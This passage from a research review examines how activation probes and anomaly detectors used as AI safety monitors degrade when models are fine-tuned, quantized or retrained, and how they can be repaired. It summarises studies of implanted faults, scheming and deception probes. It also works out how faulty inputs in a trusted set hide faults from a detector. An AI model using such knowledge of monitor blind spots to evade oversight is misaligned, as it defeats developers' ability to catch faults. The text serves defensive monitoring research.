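where $\bar q$ is the average probability of the first token, $I$ is the information that the context provides about the choice, and $R$ is the largest allowed distance between the two tokens' weight vectors. If "he" has a probability of 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, $I$ is 0.37 and $D$ must be at least $1.47/R^2$. The true minimum in this example is about $4.8/R^2$, so the bound is loose. It held for all 286 token pairs that Abrahao measured, with the relevant variance typically 21 times the minimum. For larger categories,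 the result is still a conjecture.

Longer training does not steadily tighten the categories either. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5% to 7%, and then partly recovered in most model sizes. OLMo-2, from another developer, followed a similar path. Abrahao contrasts this with *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), which found that this structure steadily dissolved in models trained on synthetic languages. Abrahao suggests that OOD scores may therefore work differently on different checkpoints, but did not test this.

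The effect of the optimizer on this geometry is also untested, since Abrahao studied existing models trained with AdamW. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the optimizers that developers of leading language models have disclosed, and all are variants of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Comparisons with SGD therefore have little practical relevance. The proof that SGD preserves the sum of the class weights also requires the final layer and the input embeddings to have separate weights. Many language models use the same weights for both, so those weights also receive gradients from their use at the input.

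### Which classifier results still apply

Predictions that rely on tight class clusters do not carry over to ordinary language models. Safety monitors also usually read middle layers, and harmful intent is not one of the classes that pretraining teaches a model to separate. The arithmetic of the detectors still applies, because rotation, rescaling and a poorly estimated covariance affect a Mahalanobis distance in the same way whichever network produced the activations.

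Some detectors designed for collapsed classifiers also work without full collapse. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) applied two of them, NCI and fDBD, to language models to detect false answers. On a base version of Llama-3.2-3B, both detectors outperformed perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under the model), which had an AUROC of 0.59.

Classifier results may be most relevant to guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe, because they have only two classes and much less ambiguous labels than other language models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that one guard model's activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line. Complete neural collapse with two classes would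 also leave activations along a single line, but the paper did not measure neural collapse.

### Building a detector

To build an anomaly detector, a developer chooses a layer and a token position, runs trusted inputs through the model and records the activations there. The developer then fits a mean and covariance, or another description of the normal range, and sets a threshold using trusted inputs that were not used in the fit.

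Training affects nearly all of these choices. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that signs of implanted faults were clearest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. A layer chosen for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

Fine-tuning can also change how useful a token position is. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the dataset excluded, such as scheming and extreme sycophancy. At a 1% false-positive rate, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of these failures on average. Adding a Mahalanobis detector on the last token raised this to 39.4% if the detector read the original pretrained model, and to 44.8% if it read the guard model. When the detector averaged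 activations over all tokens, recall was 39.3% with either model. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the guard model being trained to classify from the last token.

Adding the detector raised recall by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points across six base models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. It helped most on failures whose activations lay far from the line between safe and unsafe conversations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on familiar data can also improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs in LLaMA models.

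### Quirky language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produces through an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines normal processing using a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detection on language models with a known fault. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They fitted each detector to easy questions with four of the "Alice" names, then tested it on hard questions with different names from both groups. This setup resembles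 a case where developers can check a model's work only on easy tasks.

They tried many inputs to the detectors, including raw activations, features from sparse autoencoders (networks that describe an activation using a few entries from a large dictionary), and estimates of how internal changes would affect the answer. The scores included Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a new activation with the density around its neighbours.

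The Mahalanobis detector on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but its AUROC varied widely between tasks. The table shows AUROC averaged over all the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

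Detection was slightly better on Llama than on Mistral for these arithmetic tasks, but on Llama it was no better than chance for populations. Llama had learned the faulty rule for populations, so there was anomalous behaviour to detect. The right answers also changed sharply between the easy and hard population questions, which may have interfered with detection. Mistral and Llama differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between them to any one training choice.

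When one detector failed on a task, another would rarely have succeeded. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. In the ResNet-50 results, by contrast, performance depended heavily on the pairing of network and detector. In language models, success depended more on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in activation space than on the choice of detector. Detectors that estimated the effects of internal changes were less correlated with the others (0.60 in one comparison), but they performed worse overall.

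It is also unclear how much the detectors responded to faulty reasoning. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on questions where both rules gave the same answer (0.828) than on those where they differed (0.790), so it may have picked up on the type of prompt. Detection was easier in an earlier version of the test that used only two names, probably because the detectors could pick up on the names.

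### One method on several models

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, refitted the same detectors on six instruction-tuned models, using about 206,000 safe examples for each. They tested the detectors on harmful requests, toxic language and attempts to bypass safeguards. The table compares the recall of a Mahalanobis detector with that of a linear probe trained on labelled harmful examples, both at a 5% false-positive rate.

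| Model | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis recall | Probe AUROC | Probe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 26.4% | 0.982 | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 45.8% | 0.993 | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 40.9% | 0.972 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 45.8% | 0.993 | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 42.1% | 0.990 | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 64.1% | 0.983 | 94.2% |

Across the six models, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC varied by 0.158 and the probe's by 0.021. All six models therefore represented the harmful categories in a way that a probe could read, but harmful inputs were more unusual in some models than in others. The probe had the advantage of being trained on these categories, so the comparison provides little evidence about new kinds of harm.

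No detector trained without harmful examples was best on every model. A mixture of Gaussians had the highest AUROC on Qwen3 and GPT-oss, while methods based on sparse autoencoders did best on the other four. The six models differ in size, architecture and data as well as training recipe, so the results show how much a refitted detector's performance can vary between models, but not what causes the variation.

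*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) comes closer to testing an update. It compares three versions of each of two small Qwen models: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and one from which developers had removed the tendency to refuse. The detector finds the direction in which the activations of 200 safe prompts vary most, then flags prompts whose activations make an unusual angle with it.

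| Version | Qwen3.5-0.8B AUROC | Qwen2.5-0.5B AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.964 | 0.959 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.950 | 0.942 |
| Refusal removed | 0.952 | 0.937 |

Refitting worked almost equally well on all three versions, though Llorente-Saguer used the harmful test prompts to choose the layer. Those prompts also had nearly identical angles, so the detector may have partly responded to their common style.

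Llorente-Saguer reports that harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in Qwen3.5 (1.80 against 1.17 radians) but smaller ones in Qwen2.5 (1.34 against 1.82). This reversal may be meaningless, because a direction of greatest variation can point either way, and flipping it changes each angle $\theta$ to $\pi-\theta$. Flipping the Qwen3.5 direction would give angles of 1.34 and 1.97, close to those of Qwen2.5. The detector flags both unusually large and unusually small angles, so the reversal does not affect it, but a one-sided threshold could fail after refitting.

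### Refitting and the definition of normal

Refitting an anomaly detector doesn't require examples of harm, but the results depend heavily on which inputs the developer treats as normal. Chen and colleagues tested one detector on six models, and its AUROC ranged from 0.762 to 0.937. When they added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, the range fell to 0.265 to 0.750. On three of the models the AUROC was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rank harmless inputs as more suspicious than harmful ones.

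Adding a new kind of harmless input to the trusted set can greatly reduce false alarms on it. The combined monitor that Feng and colleagues built on Gemma 2 9B flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. After they added 20 such conversations to the detector's training data, it flagged 7.6%, and average recall on the seven kinds of failure stayed at 44.8%. This does not show whether the monitor would still catch harmful conversations in Swahili.

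The same process can make a fault look normal. Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of $s$ along some direction, and a new fault shifts them by $\delta$. If a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs used for refitting show the fault, the fitted mean moves to $\epsilon\delta$ and the variance grows to $s^2+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\delta^2$. The typical score of a faulty input is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\delta}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\delta^2}} \;<\; \sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}.$$

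With $s=1$ and $\delta=10$, the score is 10 if the trusted set is clean, 7.0 if 1% of it is faulty and 4.0 if 5% is. At 5%, the score cannot exceed 4.4, however large the shift $\delta$ is. Resetting the threshold on the same inputs makes detection worse, because if 5% of them are faulty and the threshold flags only 1% of the set, the detector must accept at least 80% of the faulty inputs.

Reusing old trusted prompts does not remove the risk, because an update may have caused the model to process these harmless prompts in a faulty way. Chen and colleagues read activations at the end of the model's reply, so a change in how the model responds would alter the data used to refit their detectors. Developers would need to check the new model's behaviour on the trusted prompts before treating its activations as normal.

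The size of the change in activations is not a reliable warning either. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on data that contained both safety training and a deliberately implanted fault. The safety training and the fault both produced large changes, and their size did not reliably distinguish them.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tries to separate ordinary changes from hidden faults by fine-tuning a reference model to reproduce the new model's activations on clean inputs. The reference model learns the ordinary changes, so large differences on other inputs may indicate a fault. Keenan and colleagues test whether small changes to the weights affect the model's losses on new and trusted inputs in similar ways, without using activations. Both methods depend on a clean set of inputs, and the reference model could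 learn to reproduce a fault if that set contained examples of it.

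## What fine-tuning and quantization do to a frozen probe

A linear probe trained before an update will usually run on the updated model without an error message, because most updates keep the size and number of the layers. Whether its scores are still valid depends on the update. Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits to save memory and computation, and is meant to leave the outputs unchanged. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples to change what the model does. Tests so far suggest that quantization seldom harms a frozen probe and that fine-tuning often does, but the damage varies greatly with the property the probe detects.

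### Numerical noise in an unchanged model

Activations vary slightly even when the weights stay the same. Because computers round numbers, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition, and on a graphics processor that order can change with the batch size, which is the number of prompts handled at once. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models to recognise positive film reviews and spam messages, then applied each one under other batch sizes and number formats to see whether this variation affected it.

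In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved the activation at the end of the prompt by a median of 0.5% to 1.3% of its length, depending on the model, or less than one degree of angle. The accuracy of probes that read the prompt changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

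Probes that read the model's reply were less stable, because rounding sometimes changed the reply. At the 20th generated token, 12.9% of verdicts changed when the two runs had produced different text, compared with 0.15% when the text matched. Overall, 2.76% of verdicts changed at this token, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because new errors and corrections nearly cancelled out. A fair test of an update should therefore run both models on the same text and compare individual verdicts as well as averages. Safety probes with strict thresholds may be more sensitive to rounding than these probes were.

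### A benchmark of twelve updates

Duan tested probes for four properties on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Property | What the probe has to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | harmful prompts from harmless ones |
| Privacy | text containing personal information from text without it |
| Refusal | unsafe prompts from safe prompts that resemble them |
| High stakes | synthetic prompts about serious and minor matters on the same topics |

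Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. For every layer and property, Duan trained five probes on different random subsets of the training data, then froze them.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

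Duan used adapters of rank 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a square matrix of width 3,584, the adapter has about 115,000 numbers to train, compared with 12.8 million in the full matrix.

Duan trained three adapters for each model, one for following general instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for removing personal information from text. Three more updates merged these adapters permanently into the weights. The last update, used only for safety training, was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantized to four bits.

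Each combination of model, property, update, layer and probe is one cell. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells, and the rest were missing because three kinds of quantized model were available only for Qwen. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC, and a failure as a final AUROC below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
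|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

A large drop occurred in 16 of the 840 quantized cells, compared with 752 of the 1,680 fine-tuned ones. The contrast held in both models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) also found that quantization had little effect. Storing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in eight or four bits changed the separation between harmful and harmless prompts by at most 4.4%.

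Merging an adapter made almost no difference, and the same cells failed either way. The damage therefore comes from the change in the weights, whether or not the adapter is merged. The merged models also add no independent evidence about fine-tuning, so the benchmark contains only eight fine-tuning runs, four adapters for each of two models. The confidence interval for LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats all 720 cells as independent observations, so it is much too narrow as a forecast for another fine-tune.

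The evidence is weak for Duan's conclusion that fine-tuning a quantized model is especially risky. The QLoRA figures come from safety training alone, whereas the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training data. The medians also differ by only 0.020, and repeating the safety training with three random seeds moved the median by up to 0.024.

### Which probes fail

The four properties differed widely. The table covers all twelve updates and gives median changes, with recall measured at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

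| Property | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% | Change in recall at 5% | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 | 7.9% | 0% |

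A third of the cells in the table are for quantized models, and quantization caused only 16 large drops across all four properties. The table therefore understates the effect of fine-tuning. Among the fine-tuned models alone, between 82% and 86% of the privacy cells must have had a large drop, compared with 8% to 12% of the refusal cells.

Although the high-stakes probe lost little AUROC, it typically caught about 12 fewer of every 100 high-stakes prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The exact figure is uncertain because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate allows only one false alarm, and recall depends on the scores of one or two prompts. The figure also applies only if the developer resets the threshold for each model. Duan does not report how many false alarms the old thresholds would have caused.

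Privacy probes may be fragile because they depend on small details, such as whether a message contains an actual phone number. Duan suggests that such details occupy directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily displace. Some of the adapters may also have directly retrained how the model handles personal information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in a smaller set of tests the privacy probes lost about as much AUROC under safety training as under privacy training (0.13 to 0.15). The privacy probes also started with the lowest AUROC, so a smaller loss was enough to push them below 0.70.

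However, training a model on a behaviour does not necessarily degrade the probe for that behaviour. The refusal probes stayed comparatively stable even when the adapter was trained to make the model refuse unsafe requests.

### Whether the signal has moved or vanished

To distinguish these two cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations and calculated the share of the lost AUROC that they recovered:

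$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}.$$

If a probe falls from 0.950 to 0.850 and a retrained one reaches 0.948, recovery is 98%. The median over 42 cells was 98.1%.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning usually moves the signal instead of erasing it. But 42 cells are a small sample, and a median doesn't show whether there were a few complete failures. A retrained probe could also reach the old AUROC by relying on a different cue, such as the wording of the prompts. Duan's repair experiments are stronger evidence on this point because they restored the original probe without fitting a new one.

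The loss also occurred beyond the last token of the prompt. In 12 cells where Duan compared the two, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's reply and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

The benchmark has a single author and covers two fairly small models, and one of its four properties is synthetic. All its fine-tunes used adapters of the same rank. It doesn't cover full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or changes to the optimizer or pretraining. Its results are about light updates to a finished model, and they don't show how well a probe would work on a model trained differently from the start.

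### Probes that survived larger updates

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that much heavier training did much less damage to probes. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two models derived from each, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek. Distillation here meant fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

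Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, and tested them only on types of prompt left out of training. One of the safe prompts is "How can I kill a Python process?" Rotation in the table is the angle between the old and new models' safety directions. Each direction points from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

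| Base model | AUROC on base | Change, distilled | Rotation, distilled | Change, chat | Rotation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

A rotation of 30 degrees sounds large, but simple geometry suggests a modest loss. If safe and unsafe prompts form two equal, round Gaussian clusters whose centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart, then

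$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A probe whose direction is off by an angle $\theta$ sees a separation of only $d\cos\theta$. With $d = 2$, a 30-degree error lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89. The frozen probes did somewhat better than this formula predicts on the distilled models. The successors also separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better than the base models did, which offset part of the loss.

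Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as it rotated the safety direction.

These results may be compatible with Duan's despite the apparent conflict. Duan's refusal probes, which also used XSTest, were the most stable of the four kinds. Tsatsos may therefore have tested a robust property, and the result might not extend to privacy. The position of the probe could also matter. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, while Duan read only the last token after adding the chat format. The model starts its reply from that token, so fine-tuning may change the activations there more.

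The probe may also be stable partly because it picks up on the wording of the prompts, which any competent language model has to represent. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, a classifier given only the text had an AUROC of 0.640, and the Llama probe was barely better at 0.669.

Distillation made the probes raise more false alarms at their default threshold, though they ranked prompts almost as well as before. At that threshold, they wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. AUROC on OR-Bench fell by at most 0.015. This resembles the Mistral case that Shire and Kim reported.

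In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested versions trained only by reinforcement learning. Their activations were almost identical to the base models' (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), and AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. Those models had changed too little to show what heavier reinforcement learning would do.

### Similar activations with different features

Fine-tuning can change activations in ways that matter to a probe even when the cosine between the old and new activations is high. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, with up to 2,000 examples each. At the three layers measured, the average cosine between activations before and after training was at least 0.96, or an angle of about 16 degrees or less.

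Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder fitted to the original model to break both sets of activations into dictionary features. The cosine similarity between the two decompositions fell much further, to 0.557 at layer 22 after training on logical inference.

The two measurements can differ this much because activations often share a large component. Suppose the activation for a harmful prompt changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), and every prompt has the 10. The cosine similarity between the two activations is 0.99, but a probe that reads only the second coordinate has lost its signal completely.

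The autoencoder may also exaggerate the change, because it sets a feature to zero when its strength falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a drop from 1.01 to 0.99 removes the feature. Chopra did not test any safety probes, so neither cosine measures how much worse such a probe would have performed.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six models. Autoencoders trained on the base models worked only 7% to 9% worse on the chat models, so most of the features they had learned still applied. But on 13% to 17% of tokens, the cosine similarity between the two versions' activations was below 0.9. Each autoencoder described an activation with 100 active features, and on these tokens the two versions shared only about 18 to 67 of them.

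Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. On their account, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones. That could make a probe less accurate even if its direction keeps its meaning. For example, a probe might rely on a feature that was active only for requests about poisons. If fine-tuning on medical questions made that feature active for drug doses as well, the probe would raise false alarms on ordinary medical questions. Refitting it would help only if some other feature still distinguished the two kinds of request.

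### The claim that one degree is enough

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report far greater fragility in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They scaled each of a language model's activations to length 1 and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise toxic comments. They then added artificial noise to simulate an update. They report that AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50 at a noise level of 0.02, which they describe as a shift of about one degree.

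The paper's equations imply a much larger shift. They add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate, and the activations have 896 or 1,024 coordinates. With 896, the noise has a typical total length of

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60.$$

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so the angle is $\arctan 0.60$, or about 31 degrees. One degree would be correct only if 0.02 were the length of the whole shift. Sahoo and colleagues also report little damage at a noise level of 0.01, which rotates the vector by about 17 degrees. Khatri's results provide another check, since ordinary rounding moves activations by more than half a degree in some models and changes almost no verdicts.

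Even an angle of 31 degrees does not explain a fall to chance. In a supporting calculation, Sahoo and colleagues assume that scores typically have magnitude 1 and that the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.60. If toxic comments scored 1 and harmless ones −1, the AUROC would still be about 0.99 with that much noise.

The paper reports a similar collapse when the simulated update adds the same vector to all activations. This changes every score by nearly the same amount, so it should hardly affect AUROC. Either the code does something that isn't in the equations, or the result is an error.

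Independent noise is also a poor model of an update. It moves each prompt's activations in a separate random direction, whereas an update applies the same new weights to every prompt, so the activations of similar prompts tend to move together. In Tsatsos's preliminary run, distillation rotated activations by an average of 16 to 38 degrees, and in the main experiment the frozen probes still worked on the distilled models. Sahoo and colleagues did not test real updates and acknowledge that these may behave differently.

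They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic comments about 20% harder to separate. But they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned one, so the difference could come from size. Their advice to retest classifiers after every update is sensible, but Duan's tests on real updates support it much better.

### Changes in behaviour and in what the model represents

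A probe can keep working while the model's behaviour changes. Messenger compared 14 models, some with modified safety training, and measured both the separation between harmful and harmless prompts and the direction of that separation. Either could change while the other stayed about the same. One model complied with nearly all the harmful requests in the test, even though both remained largely intact. A developer therefore can't confirm that a model still refuses harmful requests just by checking that an old probe still separates the prompts.

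Messenger's measurements are imprecise because each relies on only 16 pairs of prompts. The median 95% confidence interval for the separation was 3.4 standard deviations wide, about as large as the 3.5 that a model had to exceed to count as intact. Across the 14 models, those with greater separation tended to comply less (correlation −0.55), but the rank correlation was weaker (−0.42) and could be due to chance.

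A model can also contain the information when measured separation is low. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Messenger measured a separation of 0.69 standard deviations. Tsatsos's probe had an AUROC of 0.908 on the same model, or about 1.9 standard deviations by the formula above. Messenger read only the last token and used the difference between two averages, while Tsatsos averaged eight tokens and trained a classifier on hundreds of prompts. They also used different prompts.

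Fine-tuning can also change what a model represents as true. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents about an alternative reality with invented companies and people. Afterwards, Qwen3-14B also treated unrelated fictional things as more real. For example, the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

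The AUROC of a frozen probe for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on this Qwen model, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on the larger Llama-3.3-70B. The drop on Qwen may have occurred because the model itself no longer distinguished the two as clearly, rather than because the probe was out of date. In that case, refitting the probe to the true labels could hide a change that a developer would want to know about.

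Many deception probes have a related weakness because they detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found in a small controlled task that such probes can miss a model whose training led it to represent its harmful behaviour as right.

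## Checking and repairing a monitor when the model changes

How much of a monitor a developer can reuse depends on what the new model inherits from the old one.

| Change | What the new model inherits | What the developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | all the weights, rounded | usually the whole monitor |
| Fine-tuned model | the old weights as a starting point | the probe's direction, often after a repair |
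| Repeat of post-training | the pretrained weights only | the same, with less confidence |
| New pretraining run | no weights | the method, and any labels that describe prompts |

Earlier tests of a monitor are most informative about a quantized copy of the model, because quantization seldom harms a frozen probe. Some layers may still be vulnerable. Bakker and Louizos froze probes that detect unsafe requests and measured them after quantization. Average AUROC fell by less than 0.005 on Qwen2.5-7B, but by 0.023 to 0.036 on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, where most of the loss was in one layer.

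If earlier tests showed that a property was readable at the chosen layer, it probably still is after fine-tuning. But the old threshold may no longer be right, even after a short fine-tune. Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral-7B on one general dataset and two safety datasets, then measured how far a frozen probe's false-positive rate strayed from its target, on a logarithmic scale. This error was five to seven times as large with the safety data as with the general data. For all three datasets, it was larger after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400, though each dataset had only one training run.

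A developer who repeats post-training starts again from the pretrained model and redoes the instruction and safety training. The new chat model's features may shift differently from the first one's, so a monitor's test results on the first model may not hold for the second. This probably happened between Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and v0.2, where a frozen probe's recall halved. The release also changed how the model handles long inputs, but the same change between the two base models left the false-positive rate almost unchanged in a test on other prompts. Adding a training stage to an already post-trained model seems safer. Across four such steps in two families of open models, Shire and Kim found false-positive rates between 0.78 and 1.06 times their earlier values.

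After a new pretraining run, the old probe no longer works because the new model's internal coordinates don't correspond to the old model's. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. The probes performed at chance in two groups of tests and had an average AUROC of 0.639 in a third. Earlier validation shows only that the method worked on the old model, so the developer has to refit the probe and retest it on the new one.

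A version number doesn't show which kind of change has occurred. When Shire and Kim moved a frozen probe from Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.975. Such a small drop would be very unlikely if Qwen2.5 had started from new random weights, so it probably inherited weights from Qwen2.

### Label-free realignment

Label-free realignment maps the new model's activations back to the old model's coordinates, where the old probe can read them. A developer runs the same unlabelled inputs through both versions and records the activations at the same layer. Let $h_i$ be the old activation for input $i$ and $h'_i$ the new one, each after subtracting that model's average. The developer chooses the matrix $A$ that minimises

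$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert A h'_i-h_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert^2,$$

which has the solution

$$A=\Big(\sum_i h_i h_i'^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i h'_i h_i'^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. A positive $\lambda$ gives a ridge map, which is useful because $A$ has about 16.8 million entries for a model of width 4,096. A Procrustes map instead restricts $A$ to rotations and reflections.

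The old probe then scores the mapped activation. Since $w\cdot(Ah') = (A^\top w)\cdot h'$, realignment is the same as refitting the probe's direction without labels, with $A^\top w$ as the new direction.

The quarter turn in the earlier two-dimensional example shows how this works. The old probe's score is $h_1-2$, and it raises an alarm at 0 or above. Two harmless prompts had old activations of (1.5, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the turn moves them to (0, 1.5) and (−0.5, 1). Ignoring the averages and the penalty, only one matrix maps both back:

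$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A harmful prompt that was at (3, −0.5) is now at (0.5, 3). The old probe scores it −1.5 and misses it. The matrix $A$ maps it back to (3, −0.5), where it scores 1 and triggers the alarm, even though the developer found $A$ using only harmless prompts.

### Duan's repair experiment

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe. In 105 of them, the frozen probe had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111 without new labels. The repaired cases were 51 of the 54 for privacy, 27 of 54 for harmfulness, 24 of 54 for high stakes and 9 of 54 for refusal.

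Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. The typical repair far exceeded this standard. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model.

Duan also tried two controls, a random rotation and a map fitted to shuffled pairs, which matched the old model's activation for one prompt with the new model's activation for another. Both made the probes perform much worse than no repair did. The repair therefore depends on learning how the two models' activations correspond.

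These results concern AUROC, and realignment is less reliable at restoring the false-positive rate that a probe's threshold was set to give. Shire and Kim ran 27 tests of realigned probes on updated models, keeping the old thresholds. The false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with a ridge map and in 13 with a Procrustes map. One possible reason is that the ridge penalty pulls mapped activations towards the average, which changes how many scores reach the threshold. A developer who realigns a probe will therefore probably need to reset its threshold.

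### Predicting which monitors will fail

Duan also tried to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose before running it on the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and measures of how well it separated its training prompts. Duan compared these predictors with lookup tables of the average loss in similar cases.

The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC when the training data left out one update, property, family of updates or model.

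| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

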